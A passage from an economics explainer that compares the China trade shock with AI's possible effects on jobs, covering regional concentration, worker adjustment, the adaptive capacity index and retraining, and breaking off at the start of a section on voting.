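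Past offshoring could therefore soften the political effect of AI in rich countries, since jobs that have already left can't be lost there again. This effect is limited in the United States, because most of the work that Blinder considered offshorable stayed in the country. By contrast, countries that built an industry on serving foreign clients could lose jobs because of decisions by firms whose customers and shareholders are mostly elsewhere.

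### Offshorability and seniority as predictors

Offshorability has so far added little to AI exposure as a predictor of job loss. In the payroll data, adjusting for whether people can do a job from home barely changes the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work predicts a fall in junior hiring better than AI exposure does, but they attribute this to the difficulty of training people at a distance rather than to competition from abroad. None of these economists included both an offshorability index and an AI exposure score in the same comparison, so offshorability's separate contribution remains untested.

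Both kinds of score miss seniority because they rate whole occupations. Blinder gave every computer programmer 100, whether the person is a trainee or has designed the whole system. In Raymond and Dillon's study of eight technical roles, hiring for junior positions fell after a contract review by an additional 6.8 percent for each standard deviation of coding in the role, while experienced positions showed no such pattern. Neither the amount of coding nor whether the position was junior predicted on its own where hiring fell.

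They suggest this is because a junior programmer's work consists largely of separate pieces of code that someone else can easily specify, hand over and check. Experienced engineers combine coding with designing systems and taking responsibility for the result. Work that is easy to hand over and check is also easier to send abroad, so an offshorability index that rated junior and senior positions separately might predict the effects of AI better than existing ones.

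The firms in the study also hired about 13 percent fewer experienced software engineers from outside after the review, and those they did hire had finished college about 1.3 years earlier, on average, than the experienced engineers they would otherwise have hired. The study ends in mid-2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Newer AI agents can carry out whole programming tasks, and Raymond and Dillon warn that these could extend the effect to more senior staff.

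In the China shock, people often lost jobs they had held for years. AI's clearest effect so far is on people who have not yet been hired. They do not appear in layoff statistics and have no closed workplace to point to. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have risen among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs.

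## How concentrated the losses are by place

Chinese import competition hit a small number of places very hard, while AI-exposed jobs make up a similar share of jobs almost everywhere. The comparison's third premise, that losses fall heavily on a few places, therefore fits AI poorly. But evenly spread losses can still be large, and how much the two cases differ depends partly on how economists measure exposure.

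### Why concentration matters

About 30 million American jobs end each year through layoffs and business closures, even outside recessions, according to EIG. Unemployment usually stays low because other employers are hiring at the same time. The China shock was small compared with these routine losses. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, which is less than 300,000 a year, or about 1 percent of the usual annual total.

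Suppose a town has 10,000 jobs and turnover at the national rate, so about 2,000 jobs end each year and employers create about as many. If Chinese competition eliminates 20 more jobs, hardly anyone will notice. If a furniture factory with 1,000 workers closes, the number of people who lose a job that year rises by half, and there are no extra openings for them. The factory workers also eat out less and put off repairing their cars, so restaurants and garages cut staff too. Ozimek, now EIG's chief economist and a co-author of its comparison, said on The New Bazaar podcast's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026) that job losses "start to become demand shocks" once they are a large enough share of a local economy.

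Most economists did not expect losses to be so concentrated by place. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, describe the earlier view that workers would move between industries and regions until everyone with similar skills shared the loss. On that view, a furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, would end up little worse off than a service worker in Houston.

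### What Chinese imports did to exposed places

In their 2013 study, Autor and colleagues compared 722 commuting zones over the 1990s and again from 2000 to 2007, using the local exposure formula. The table shows what happened, on average, when a zone's exposure rose by $1,000 per worker over ten years:

| Outcome in the commuting zone | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Workers in manufacturing | −4.2% |
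| Workers in all other sectors | −0.3% (not significant) |
| Unemployed people | +4.9% |
| People neither working nor looking for work | +2.1% |
| Weekly pay in manufacturing | +0.2% (not significant) |
| Weekly pay in all other sectors | −0.8% |
| Yearly household wage income per working-age adult | −$549 |
| Yearly government benefits per resident | +$58 |

Employment outside manufacturing did not rise, as it would have if other local employers had absorbed the factory workers. Pay outside manufacturing fell. Lower spending at local businesses would push that pay down, and so would competition from former factory workers. Pay inside manufacturing held up, perhaps because factories kept their most productive workers.

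Overall, the share of working-age residents with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points for each $1,000 rise in imports per worker. The invented furniture town, with a score of $2,000, would lose about 1.5 points. Between 1991 and 2007, imports per worker rose by $5,820 in Providence, Rhode Island, but by only $660 in New Orleans, according to *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015). The 2013 estimates would imply a fall of about 4.5 points in Providence and half a point in New Orleans.

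Autor and colleagues found that the zones Chinese competition later hit hard had not lost factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s. They checked those decades because a long decline in American manufacturing could have produced the same pattern if China happened to compete with towns that were already failing.

They also found that zones whose occupations were more offshorable did not lose significantly more manufacturing jobs, after adjusting for imports and the share of routine work. The products a zone made predicted its losses better than whether its workers' duties could be done from abroad. This result covers only manufacturing jobs, so it doesn't show whether zones with offshorable office work lost office jobs.

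### How long the damage lasted

China's manufacturing exports grew about 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 1991 to 2010, but no faster from 2010 to 2018. Autor and colleagues therefore had nearly a decade in which to look for a recovery in local economies after Chinese competition stopped growing.

They found that exposed places were still behind in 2019. They estimate that import competition lowered the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points from 2000 to 2019, or 55 percent of the actual fall. Overall employment fell by 86 percent of this amount, so other sectors made up for very little of the loss. Later work by Autor and colleagues found that the number of jobs in these places rebounded after 2010, but the share of residents with a job stayed low.

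The 55 percent figure needs more caution than the local results. The method measures only differences between places, so estimating a share of the national decline requires assuming that imports did not raise or lower manufacturing employment in the comparison zones. In a published comment on the study, Bertrand (2021) separated the question of how much the China shock contributed to the national decline from the question of lasting harm in extremely exposed communities. The harm in those communities was probably absolute, though, as well as relative to other places. Even with generous estimates of what shoppers saved on Chinese goods, Autor and colleagues calculate that average real incomes fell in a substantial number of commuting zones.

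Other concentrated losses also had lasting effects. Employment in coal regions was still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. Import competition did more damage than either the coal decline or the Great Recession, but all three followed a similar pattern. Places that depended on a narrow range of industries fared worse, which fits the idea that concentration itself slows recovery. Autor and colleagues also found that education played a role, and they do not claim to have a complete explanation.

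### Places exposed to computers

Computers are in some ways a closer precedent for AI than Chinese factories, because they took over office tasks in every region. In the 2015 study, Autor and colleagues compared the two shocks. They measured a zone's exposure to computers by the share of its workers in routine occupations, which they defined as the third of all occupations where rule-following tasks mattered most relative to other tasks.

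The places most exposed to computers and the places most exposed to trade with China were mostly different. Routine work was common in factory regions around the Great Lakes and in the Southeast, and in New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles, where many people did clerical work. Exposure to China was highest in a smaller set of towns that made furniture, toys, clothing and shoes, many in states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure was about zero when zones were weighted by population. When every zone counted equally, it was 0.21 in 1990 and 0.31 in 2000, largely because thinly populated rural zones had little of either.

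The two shocks also had different effects. Imports reduced employment in all the main occupation groups in manufacturing, including managers and technical staff. Places with a lot of routine work lost routine jobs, but gained enough professional and manual jobs that total employment did not detectably fall.

Despite that last result, computers could have eliminated a good many jobs in the more exposed places without the study detecting it. In a regression that includes both kinds of exposure, one additional percentage point of routine work is associated with a fall of 0.21 points per decade in the share of residents employed. A zone at the 75th percentile had nearly 4 points more routine work than a zone at the 25th, which implies a difference of about 0.8 points in employment. The same comparison for imports gives about 0.9 points. The import estimate is precise, but the margin of error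 for computers runs from a fall of about 2.6 points to a rise of about 1 point. A regression that considers computers alone gives a difference of only 0.2 points, also with a wide margin.

### The Economic Innovation Group's comparison

EIG applied a similar comparison to AI. For the China shock, it sorted workers by how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 relative to the output of the industry they worked in:

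| Growth of Chinese imports relative to industry output | Share of American workers | Industries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | Everything outside manufacturing, and some factories |
| Less than 15 percentage points | 14% | Less affected manufacturing |
| 15 percentage points or more | 5% | Tires (15), computers (54), toys (70), footwear (77) |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The most exposed group had about 6 million workers, roughly a third of everyone in manufacturing.

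The 82 percent figure reflects only direct competition. A waiter in a furniture town counts as unexposed, even though Autor and colleagues found that pay outside manufacturing fell in such places. The China shock therefore affected more people than these groups show, but mostly people who lived near the factories.

For AI, EIG used the Eloundou exposure scores. Since nobody knows what share of a worker's tasks AI has to take over before the job is at risk, EIG tried several cutoffs. Less than 1 percent of Americans work in occupations where AI could do at least 90 percent of the tasks, but about 27 percent work in occupations where it could do at least half.

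EIG found that the ten commuting zones most exposed to China had, on average, 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone. The next 40 had 3.2 times the average, and the 50 after that had 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI had only about 1.2 times the average AI exposure.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a similar pattern. It scored 386 metropolitan areas by the share of skills in local job advertisements that generative AI could largely or fully take over. The average was 44 percent, and scores ranged from about 40 to 59 percent. San Jose had the highest score, followed by Seattle and Washington. The top ten averaged about 52 percent, again 1.2 times the overall average.

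### How measurement affects the contrast

Average exposure scores make places look more alike than their job losses might be. Suppose AI could do 60 percent of the tasks in office jobs and 20 percent of the tasks in all other jobs. One town has 40 percent of its workers in offices and another has 30 percent:

| | First town | Second town | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in office jobs | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |
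| Average exposure score | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 1.13 |

If employers cut only office jobs, and cut the same fraction of them in both towns, the first town loses a third more jobs as a share of its workforce. The towns' average scores differ by only 13 percent, because they include the small amounts of AI exposure in jobs that nobody loses. The Indeed scores probably understate the differences between metro areas in the same way, since even the lowest-scoring areas are at about 40.

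EIG's ratio may be less affected. Ozimek said on The New Bazaar that AI-exposed workers are about 20 percent overrepresented in the most exposed places, which sounds like a count of workers above a cutoff instead of an average of scores. But the larger the exposed group is nationally, the lower the highest ratio any place can reach. If 27 percent of all workers are exposed, a city where everyone is exposed has only 3.7 times the national share. The group most exposed to China was 5 percent of workers, so in principle a town could have had 20 times the national share.

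This ceiling reflects a real difference between the shocks, because work that a quarter of the country does can't be as concentrated as toy making. It also means that losses could be much more concentrated than exposure if AI displaces only a few kinds of workers. For example, Jensen and Kletzer found that software publishing was heavily concentrated in Seattle. If AI mainly replaced programmers, a few cities would take a large part of the losses, though the rest would be more spread out because banks, hospitals and government also employ programmers.

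The ratios also leave out the size of the shock. If losses are proportional to exposure, an even shock can hurt the most exposed places as much as a concentrated one:

| | Average loss of jobs | Exposure of the top ten zones, relative to average | Loss in the top ten zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated shock | 1% | 5.8 | 5.8% |
| Even shock | 5% | 1.2 | 6.0% |

The China shock eliminated between 1 and 2 percent of the country's jobs, so the loss in the first row is roughly the right size. The 5 percent in the second row is only an illustration. With a loss that large, the worst-hit places would lose about as much as in the first row, and the average place would lose nearly as much as the worst-hit ones. Displaced workers would also have no booming region to move to.

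EIG thinks AI is unlikely to displace most of the exposed 27 percent quickly. Replacing millions of workers would take a lot of computing hardware, and equipment shortages and opposition to data centers are already slowing construction. These are reasons to expect a slower shock, though it could still become a large one.

### Whether national policy works better against an even shock

EIG also argues that policy could do more about a large national job loss than it could about the China shock. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country. When factories closed in North Carolina while most of the country was doing well, the Fed had little reason to cut rates, and much of the benefit of a cut would have gone to places that didn't need it. If AI reduced employment and spending everywhere, lower rates would help everywhere. Ozimek said on the podcast that Congress could also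 spend more, and that the rapid growth from AI should make this easier to afford.

This is a good answer to the spiral in which layoffs reduce spending, which causes more layoffs, but a weaker one to displacement itself, because extra spending helps displaced bookkeepers only if it creates jobs they can do. The Fed also can't cut rates freely when inflation is high. EIG itself notes that prices of information processing equipment have been rising at the fastest pace since 1959, partly because of demand for AI.

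The Great Recession was a national shock, and the Fed cut its main interest rate almost to zero. Even so, Autor and colleagues found in a 2021 study that the places the recession hit hardest still had lower employment ten years after it officially ended. National policy presumably prevented a worse outcome, but it did not remove the differences between places.

Policies aimed at particular places would be less useful against job losses from AI than against those from trade. Skidmore (2021), in a summary written for the Brookings Institution, reports that Hanson's suggestions for areas hit by trade include larger unemployment payments or tax credits and training designed for the region. If AI displaces a similar share of workers in every region, help for the ten worst-hit places would miss nearly everyone who needs it.

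### The "wired belt" estimates

Chakravorti bases his prediction of a "wired belt" on *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a study he conducted with Christina Filipovic and Abidemi Adisa at Digital Planet, his research center at Tufts. They estimate that AI puts 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, or about 6 percent, at risk over the next two to five years. The estimate falls to 2.7 million if adoption is slower and rises to 19.5 million if it is faster. Their central estimate of lost income is $757 billion a year. Fortune (2026) paired the 9.3 million jobs with $200 billion, which is the low end of the study's range for lost income.

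Chakravorti and colleagues try to go beyond exposure and predict job losses. Their published method has five main steps:

1. They use records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to estimate which tasks people already hand over to AI. They assume that AI already does 25 percent of the most automated tasks and scale the others to match.
2. They move every task forward by the same distance along an S-shaped adoption curve.
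3. For each occupation, they calculate how much work remains and whether the remaining work needs more or less expertise. They convert this into a change in employment using the historical relationship that Autor and Thompson found.
4. They reduce the predicted loss for jobs that involve physical work.
5. They apply each occupation's national loss rate to the number of people who do that job in each metropolitan area, and add up the results.

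The second step largely determines the size of the estimate. If *a* is the share of a task that AI does now, the share it does later is:

**future share = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − a) ÷ a) × e⁻⁵)**

If AI now does a task 0.1 percent of the time, the formula raises that share to about 13 percent. A share of 1 percent rises to 60 percent, and a share of 10 percent rises to 94 percent. Small differences in how people use chatbots today therefore become large differences in predicted job losses. The 5 in the formula is an assumption, and the Digital Planet methodology states that it does not correspond to any fixed number of years. The two-to-five-year horizon is a separate judgment that the calculation does not support.

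Because of the last step, the map reflects only each place's mix of occupations. The study's expected job loss for computer programmers is 55 percent, whether they work in San Jose or Omaha. But employers in one city may adopt AI faster than those in another, or grow fast enough to keep their staff. The study also leaves out any jobs that AI creates, so its figures are gross losses.

The metropolitan areas most vulnerable by share of local jobs include San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle, along with university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor. Kokomo, Indiana, is among the least vulnerable. New York and Los Angeles would lose the most jobs, mainly because they are so big. New York would lose more than 600,000 of about 9 million jobs, or roughly 7 percent, which is close to the national average. The study also reports that California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois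 would account for four out of ten job losses, but about 37 percent of Americans live in those states, so this is little evidence of concentration.

The District of Columbia has a higher estimated loss than any state, at 11.3 percent, or about 1.8 times the national rate. That ratio is larger than the 1.2 in EIG's comparison, as expected from a method that turns small differences in exposure into large differences in job loss. It is still far below 5.8, and the District is a central city, counted without its suburbs, that has an unusually large share of office work.

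The study therefore gives some support to Chakravorti's list of vulnerable places, but not to the idea that AI losses will be as concentrated as those in the Rust Belt. The national total is more worrying, because a 6 percent loss in the average place would slightly exceed the 5.8 percent loss in the worst-hit zones of the concentrated example.

Some of the places on the list have faced this kind of shock before. Autor and colleagues found that, among the 40 largest commuting zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed to Chinese imports, San Jose partly because it made computers. San Jose now ranks first among major metropolitan areas in both the Tufts and the Indeed data. Washington was one of the large zones least exposed to Chinese imports and is now one of the most exposed to AI.

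### Evidence from job advertisements

There seem to be no direct estimates yet of how many jobs each metropolitan area has lost to AI. The closest evidence comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, which reports that the level of job postings is somewhat lower in highly exposed areas than elsewhere. Its exposure scores use job advertisements from the 12 months to May 2026.

We would expect this if AI were reducing hiring in San Jose and Seattle, but these cities also depend on technology companies, which cut back after the 2021 hiring boom for other reasons. Indeed does not try to separate the two causes. Job advertisements are also counted where the employer lists the job, but a remote worker who would have filled it may live and shop in another state. Remote work could therefore spread the losses even more evenly than employers' locations suggest.

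## Whether displaced workers move or change occupation

The fourth premise of the comparison is that workers who lose their jobs stay in the same place and the same line of work. They can instead move to another place, industry or occupation, and which move helps depends on why they lost the job. For example, a bookkeeper laid off by a furniture factory in Hickory could change place by taking a bookkeeping job at a factory in Houston, or change industry by taking one at the Hickory hospital. Driving the hospital's van would change both industry and occupation.

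Chinese imports threatened furniture makers but not hospitals, so a worker could escape the competition by changing industry. AI can do bookkeeping in any industry and any city. A bookkeeper displaced by AI might therefore have to change occupation, which often means giving up skills that took years to learn. The main studies of how American workers adjusted to the China shock tracked their moves between places and industries, but not between occupations.

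### Losses by level of pay

Low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports lost about 1.2 years of earnings, according to a widely quoted result from *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014). The paper used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 people with steady jobs around 1990, and compared workers of similar age, pay and work history whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. It measured an industry's exposure as the growth in imports of its products from China between 1991 and 2007, divided by total US purchases of those products in 1991. Among manufacturing workers, exposure was 0.6 percent at the 25th percentile and 7.3 percent at the 75th.

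Between 1992 and 2007, a worker at the 75th percentile of trade exposure earned less in total than a similar worker at the 25th, by 46 percent of one year's initial pay. Hardly any of this gap came from whole calendar years without work. The more exposed workers mostly earned less in years when they worked, because of lower wages, fewer hours or unemployment for part of the year. The records don't separate these causes. Federal disability benefits replaced only about 5 percent of the lost income.

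The loss depended heavily on what workers had earned before. This table converts the study's estimates into years of initial earnings, again comparing the 75th percentile with the 25th:

| Initial pay, relative to people of the same age | At the original employer | At other manufacturers | Outside manufacturing, or industry unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.59 | +0.06 | −0.69 | −1.22 |
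| Middle third | −0.57 | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.67 |
| Highest third | −0.61 | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.01 |

All three groups lost about the same amount at their original employers. The best-paid third made up for it elsewhere, mostly by leaving manufacturing. The lowest-paid third spent about as much time outside manufacturing as less exposed workers did, but earned less there. The margin of error on the best-paid third's total runs from a loss of about 0.3 years to a gain of about 0.3 years, so any loss was small. How they avoided larger losses is less certain, because their gain outside manufacturing is not statistically significant on its own.

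Many workers who changed employers went to other industries that were also losing sales to China. Autor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the exposure of a worker's 1991 industry and that of their 2007 industry. It would have been only 0.17 if everyone who left their original employer had moved to an unexposed industry. Low-paid workers in particular tended to move from one factory to another.

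Among workers without a college degree in 2000, 43 percent of those in manufacturing were in the top third of American earners, compared with 23 percent of those in other sectors, according to Autor and colleagues. Leaving manufacturing could mean a large pay cut, so a displaced worker might reasonably have taken another factory job even if it was unlikely to last.

The 2014 study found little sign that many workers moved to find work. Those in exposed industries earned less both in their original commuting zones and in other zones. If many had moved, their earnings in other zones should have risen.

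### How a place can recover while its workers do not

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked Census Bureau records to follow places and workers from 2000 to 2019. By 2019, a commuting zone one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its working-age population in 2000, relative to less exposed zones, but had gained jobs equal to 3.5 percent of it in other sectors. It therefore had more jobs overall, and most of the rebound came after 2010. The share of working-age residents with a job was still about 1 percentage point lower, although by 2019 this difference was no longer statistically significant.

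The employment rate can fall while the number of jobs rises if the working-age population grows faster. Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age residents, of whom 7,000 have jobs. If it gains 211 jobs, the increase that the study implies, but its employment rate falls from 70 to 69 percent, its working-age population must have grown by about 450, to 10,450.

The records also show where the additional workers came from:

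| Source of the change in local employment by 2019 | Percent of working-age population in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Young people who reached working age after 2000 | +1.68 |
| Adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +1.04 |
| Fewer local workers leaving for jobs elsewhere | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.58 |
| More workers leaving employment | −0.42 |
| Remainder | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **+2.11** |

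The new workers were more likely than the old ones to be women, immigrants, US-born Hispanics or college graduates. They mostly went into services such as shops, health care and schools. About two-thirds of the overall growth in employment was in jobs in the bottom third by pay. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers helped create these jobs by staying in town, where their Social Security and Medicare benefits brought in money and paid for local care. The data fit this explanation, but the study did not test it.

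Manufacturing employment fell mainly because fewer young people took factory jobs, which accounts for 56 percent of the decline. Workers switching to other sectors account for less than 15 percent. A town could therefore replace its lost factory jobs within two decades without the factory workers finding new work.

For people who already worked in manufacturing in 2000, the results are more mixed. Out of every 100 such workers still of working age in 2019, one standard deviation of exposure had these effects:

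- About 2.5 more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone.
- About 1.6 fewer worked in another zone.
- About 1.2 fewer worked in manufacturing in the same zone.

In 2010, the employment rate of workers from trade-exposed areas was about 1 percentage point lower than that of similar workers elsewhere. By 2019 their employment had mostly caught up, but their earnings had not. Those who started in the middle third of earners were more likely to fall into the bottom third and less likely to reach the top, even if they kept a manufacturing job in the same place. Employment among those who started in the top third fell in the first decade but had nearly recovered by 2019, which is broadly consistent with the 2014 study.

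In an essay on the same research, Autor and colleagues describe these workers as "largely frozen" in manufacturing and in their original locations. This is more accurate about location than about industry, because exposed workers did become more likely to leave manufacturing. But too few left to account for much of the growth in local jobs outside manufacturing.

The researchers offer several possible reasons why people stayed. Workers may have lacked the money to move or wanted to remain near family. Government benefits and falling rents made staying more affordable. Similar towns were losing factories too, so there may have been nowhere better to go. The data do not show which reason mattered most.

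White workers account for the whole decline in moves to jobs elsewhere, while Black and Hispanic workers left exposed zones more often. College graduates moved into and out of these zones more often, while people without degrees moved less. But other researchers found that less educated Americans did move away after the decline of coal and after some mass layoffs.

### Why AI-exposed workers might cope better

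EIG uses the differences by pay and education to argue that AI will do less lasting harm than Chinese imports did. It compared the 5 percent of workers most exposed to China with workers in occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks:

| | Most exposed to China | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | Majority | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
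| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

AI-exposed workers are more likely to have a bachelor's degree than workers exposed to Chinese import competition were, only partly because Americans are better educated now than in the early 1990s. Workers exposed to Chinese imports were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have a degree than the workforce of their time. AI-exposed workers are 13 to 30 points more likely to have one than the workforce of 2021 and 2022, depending on the cutoff for exposure.

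EIG infers that AI-exposed workers will find it easier to move and to use their skills in other jobs. It points out that the Great Recession also did less harm to better-educated workers, who were less likely to lose their jobs and, if they did, less likely to end up in part-time or lower-paid work. The economist Danny Yagan found that workers with the highest earnings before that recession were the least likely to be jobless in 2015.

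The difference in pay justifies only modest optimism, at least for the broad group in the table. The losses in the 2014 study average 0.63 years of earnings if a third of workers are in each pay group, and 0.54 years if 43 percent are in the top group and the rest are split evenly between the other two. Nearly two-thirds of workers in EIG's narrowest group, where AI could do at least 90 percent of the tasks, are in the top third of earners. The same calculation gives an average loss of about 0.32 years for this group, but it makes up less than 1 percent of the workforce.

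The difference in education is larger, but the 2014 study had no data on education, so we can't tell from its results by pay how much a degree helped. In other research on job loss, findings are mixed on whether education reduces the losses. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite one study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages and high school dropouts lost only 3 percent, perhaps because the graduates had more skills that were useful only to their old employers. They also cite a Swedish study that found smaller losses for the better educated.

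### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure directly how well workers could get through a job loss, which they call adaptive capacity. Their index covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9 percent of American workers. For each occupation, they combined four measures:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's liquid wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
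- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or expected to grow.
- **Local job density:** how many jobs there are per square mile in the areas where these workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They put each measure on a common scale, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, and gave all four equal weight:

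**raw score = (savings + transferable skills + job density − share aged 55 or over) ÷ 4**

They then converted the raw scores to ranks between 0 and 1. An occupation with a rank of 0.75 has more adaptive capacity than the occupations of three-quarters of American workers.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity (strictly, above the median). Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and the remaining 4.5 million are in between. Some highly exposed occupations have very different scores:

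| Highly exposed occupation | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 1.00 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.99 | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 0.97 | 79,000 |
| Receptionists | 0.30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 0.23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants* | 0.14 | 1.7 million |

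*Excludes legal and executive secretaries.

The group of 6.1 million spans only ten occupations, and office clerks and secretaries make up more than two-thirds of it. Receptionists narrowly miss the cutoff. Women hold about 86 percent of the jobs, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The China shock, by contrast, hit an industry that employed mostly men.

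These workers' share of employment is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerks. The highest shares are mostly in the Mountain West and Midwest, though big cities have the largest numbers of these workers. San Jose and Seattle, which rank near the top for AI exposure, have below-average shares. So a map of exposed jobs is a poor guide to where workers would struggle most. But the differences between places are modest, as they are for exposure itself. The share is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas.

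Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.50 with adaptive capacity, due more to wealth and location than to skills. Its correlation is 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people pay their bills and search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. A worker with a high adaptive capacity score could therefore probably withstand a job loss, but would not necessarily move or find equally good work.

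The index also gives each occupation a single score, so an office clerk with a high-earning spouse has the same score as one who lives alone and has no savings. The overall correlation holds when Manning and Aguirre build the index in other ways, but the scores of individual occupations depend more on how it is built.

### When the alternatives are exposed too

EIG's inference depends on displaced workers having somewhere better to go. In the China shock, the best-paid workers could leave manufacturing for sectors with no Chinese competition. But if AI displaces a financial analyst, the most similar jobs involve the same kind of desk work, much of which AI can also do. Moving to another city might not help either, since most cities have similar shares of exposed jobs. EIG counts both this even spread and educated workers' willingness to move as reasons for optimism, but workers gain less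 by moving if job losses are spread just as evenly.

The adaptive capacity index largely misses this problem. Suppose a clerk could move into two occupations of equal size, with skill matches of 0.9 and 0.5. The average match, weighted by employment, is 0.7. If AI were expected to halve employment in both, the average would still be 0.7, even though half the jobs would be gone. Halving employment in only the closer match would lower the average just to 0.63. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index may work best when one occupation loses jobs and related ones stay stable.

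Some exposed occupations may still grow, and EIG expects that AI able to displace many workers would also raise demand for other kinds of work. But the new jobs may not suit displaced workers. An analyst who becomes an electrician may be safer from AI but has to start again as a trainee.

Evidence on retraining gives some idea of how often workers can change occupation. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million spells of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024, comparing trainees with similar job-seekers who received only job-search help. For workers from highly AI-exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

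According to an earlier summary of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than exposed workers who chose more general training. The summary also attributes most of the gains to the years when employers were shortest of staff. If AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once, retraining would probably pay less just when more people needed it. The trainees were also mostly low earners, so the results are a weak guide to how displaced lawyers or analysts would do.

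*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is less encouraging. It covers more than 23 million records from the same federal program between 2017 and 2023. Participants rarely moved into less routine work, and many went back to their old field. Their pay often rose, but possibly only because they had enrolled when their earnings were unusually low. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because routine work is not the same as AI-exposed work and many of the records probably belong to people who had no occupational training. Training may help those who complete it even if it doesn't move many people out of exposed work.

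### Demand for graduates

The evidence that educated workers adapt well also comes from a period when employers wanted more of them. In the commuting zones exposed to Chinese imports, the number of employed graduates kept rising at every level of pay while manufacturing declined. Some of the firms that cut factory jobs were adding jobs in design, management and marketing, usually in other places with more educated workforces. AI can now do part of this work. Marketing managers, for example, score among the highest for adaptive capacity, but AI could speed up much of their job.

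EIG could fairly answer that graduates also did better in the Great Recession, when demand for nearly all workers fell. It also notes that for more than 80 years the least educated third of workers have had higher unemployment than the most educated third, usually at least twice as high. This is good evidence that graduates' advantage does not depend on a boom. But no shock in that period mainly affected the work graduates do. The closest case is the growth of service imports from China and India. White-collar workers who moved to lower-paid occupations in response lost about 15 percent of their earnings.

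### People who have no job to lose

Most of this evidence concerns people who already had jobs, whereas AI's clearest effect so far is a fall in hiring of beginners. The adaptive capacity index is a poor guide to how beginners will fare, because it counts a young workforce as an advantage and measures the savings of people already in the occupation. A graduate who can't get a first job as a software developer doesn't have the savings that existing developers have built up.

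The China shock also affected people who had not yet started work, since fewer young people went into factory work. It is hard to find out what happened to them because Autor and colleagues can observe where people live only when they have jobs, and nobody can identify which teenagers would have worked in a factory if China had exported less.

Beginners have one advantage, since they have not spent decades learning a declining occupation and can choose another field. New entrants did most of the adjusting in places exposed to competition from Chinese imports. Most studies that Manning and Aguirre review find that job loss hurts older workers more. But they cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession can earn less for years, and a small loss early in a career can add up to a large one.

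Those who do get hired may still be vulnerable. In the 2014 study, exposed workers who had been with their employer for less than five years lost about a year of earnings, compared with about an eighth of a year for those who had been there longer. Age made little difference. If AI later leads to layoffs, people who recently found a job in an exposed occupation could be hit hardest, even if they are well educated.

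## How voters responded to import competition and factory layoffs

Most factory workers in the places hit by Chinese imports stayed and kept voting in communities that had declined. The last premise of the comparison with AI is that such losses change how people vote. Studies of the United States and Western Europe find that they do, but the American studies differ on which party gained. Much of this variation comes from differences in who held office, where each party stood on trade, and whether researchers counted votes or seats.

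### Four possible responses

Suppose a machinist in Michigan voted for Barack Obama in 2012, lost a factory job in 2015 and voted for Donald Trump in 2016. The job loss could have led to this vote in at least four ways:

- **Anti-incumbent voting.** The machinist votes against the party in office because of the loss, whatever the party's ideology.
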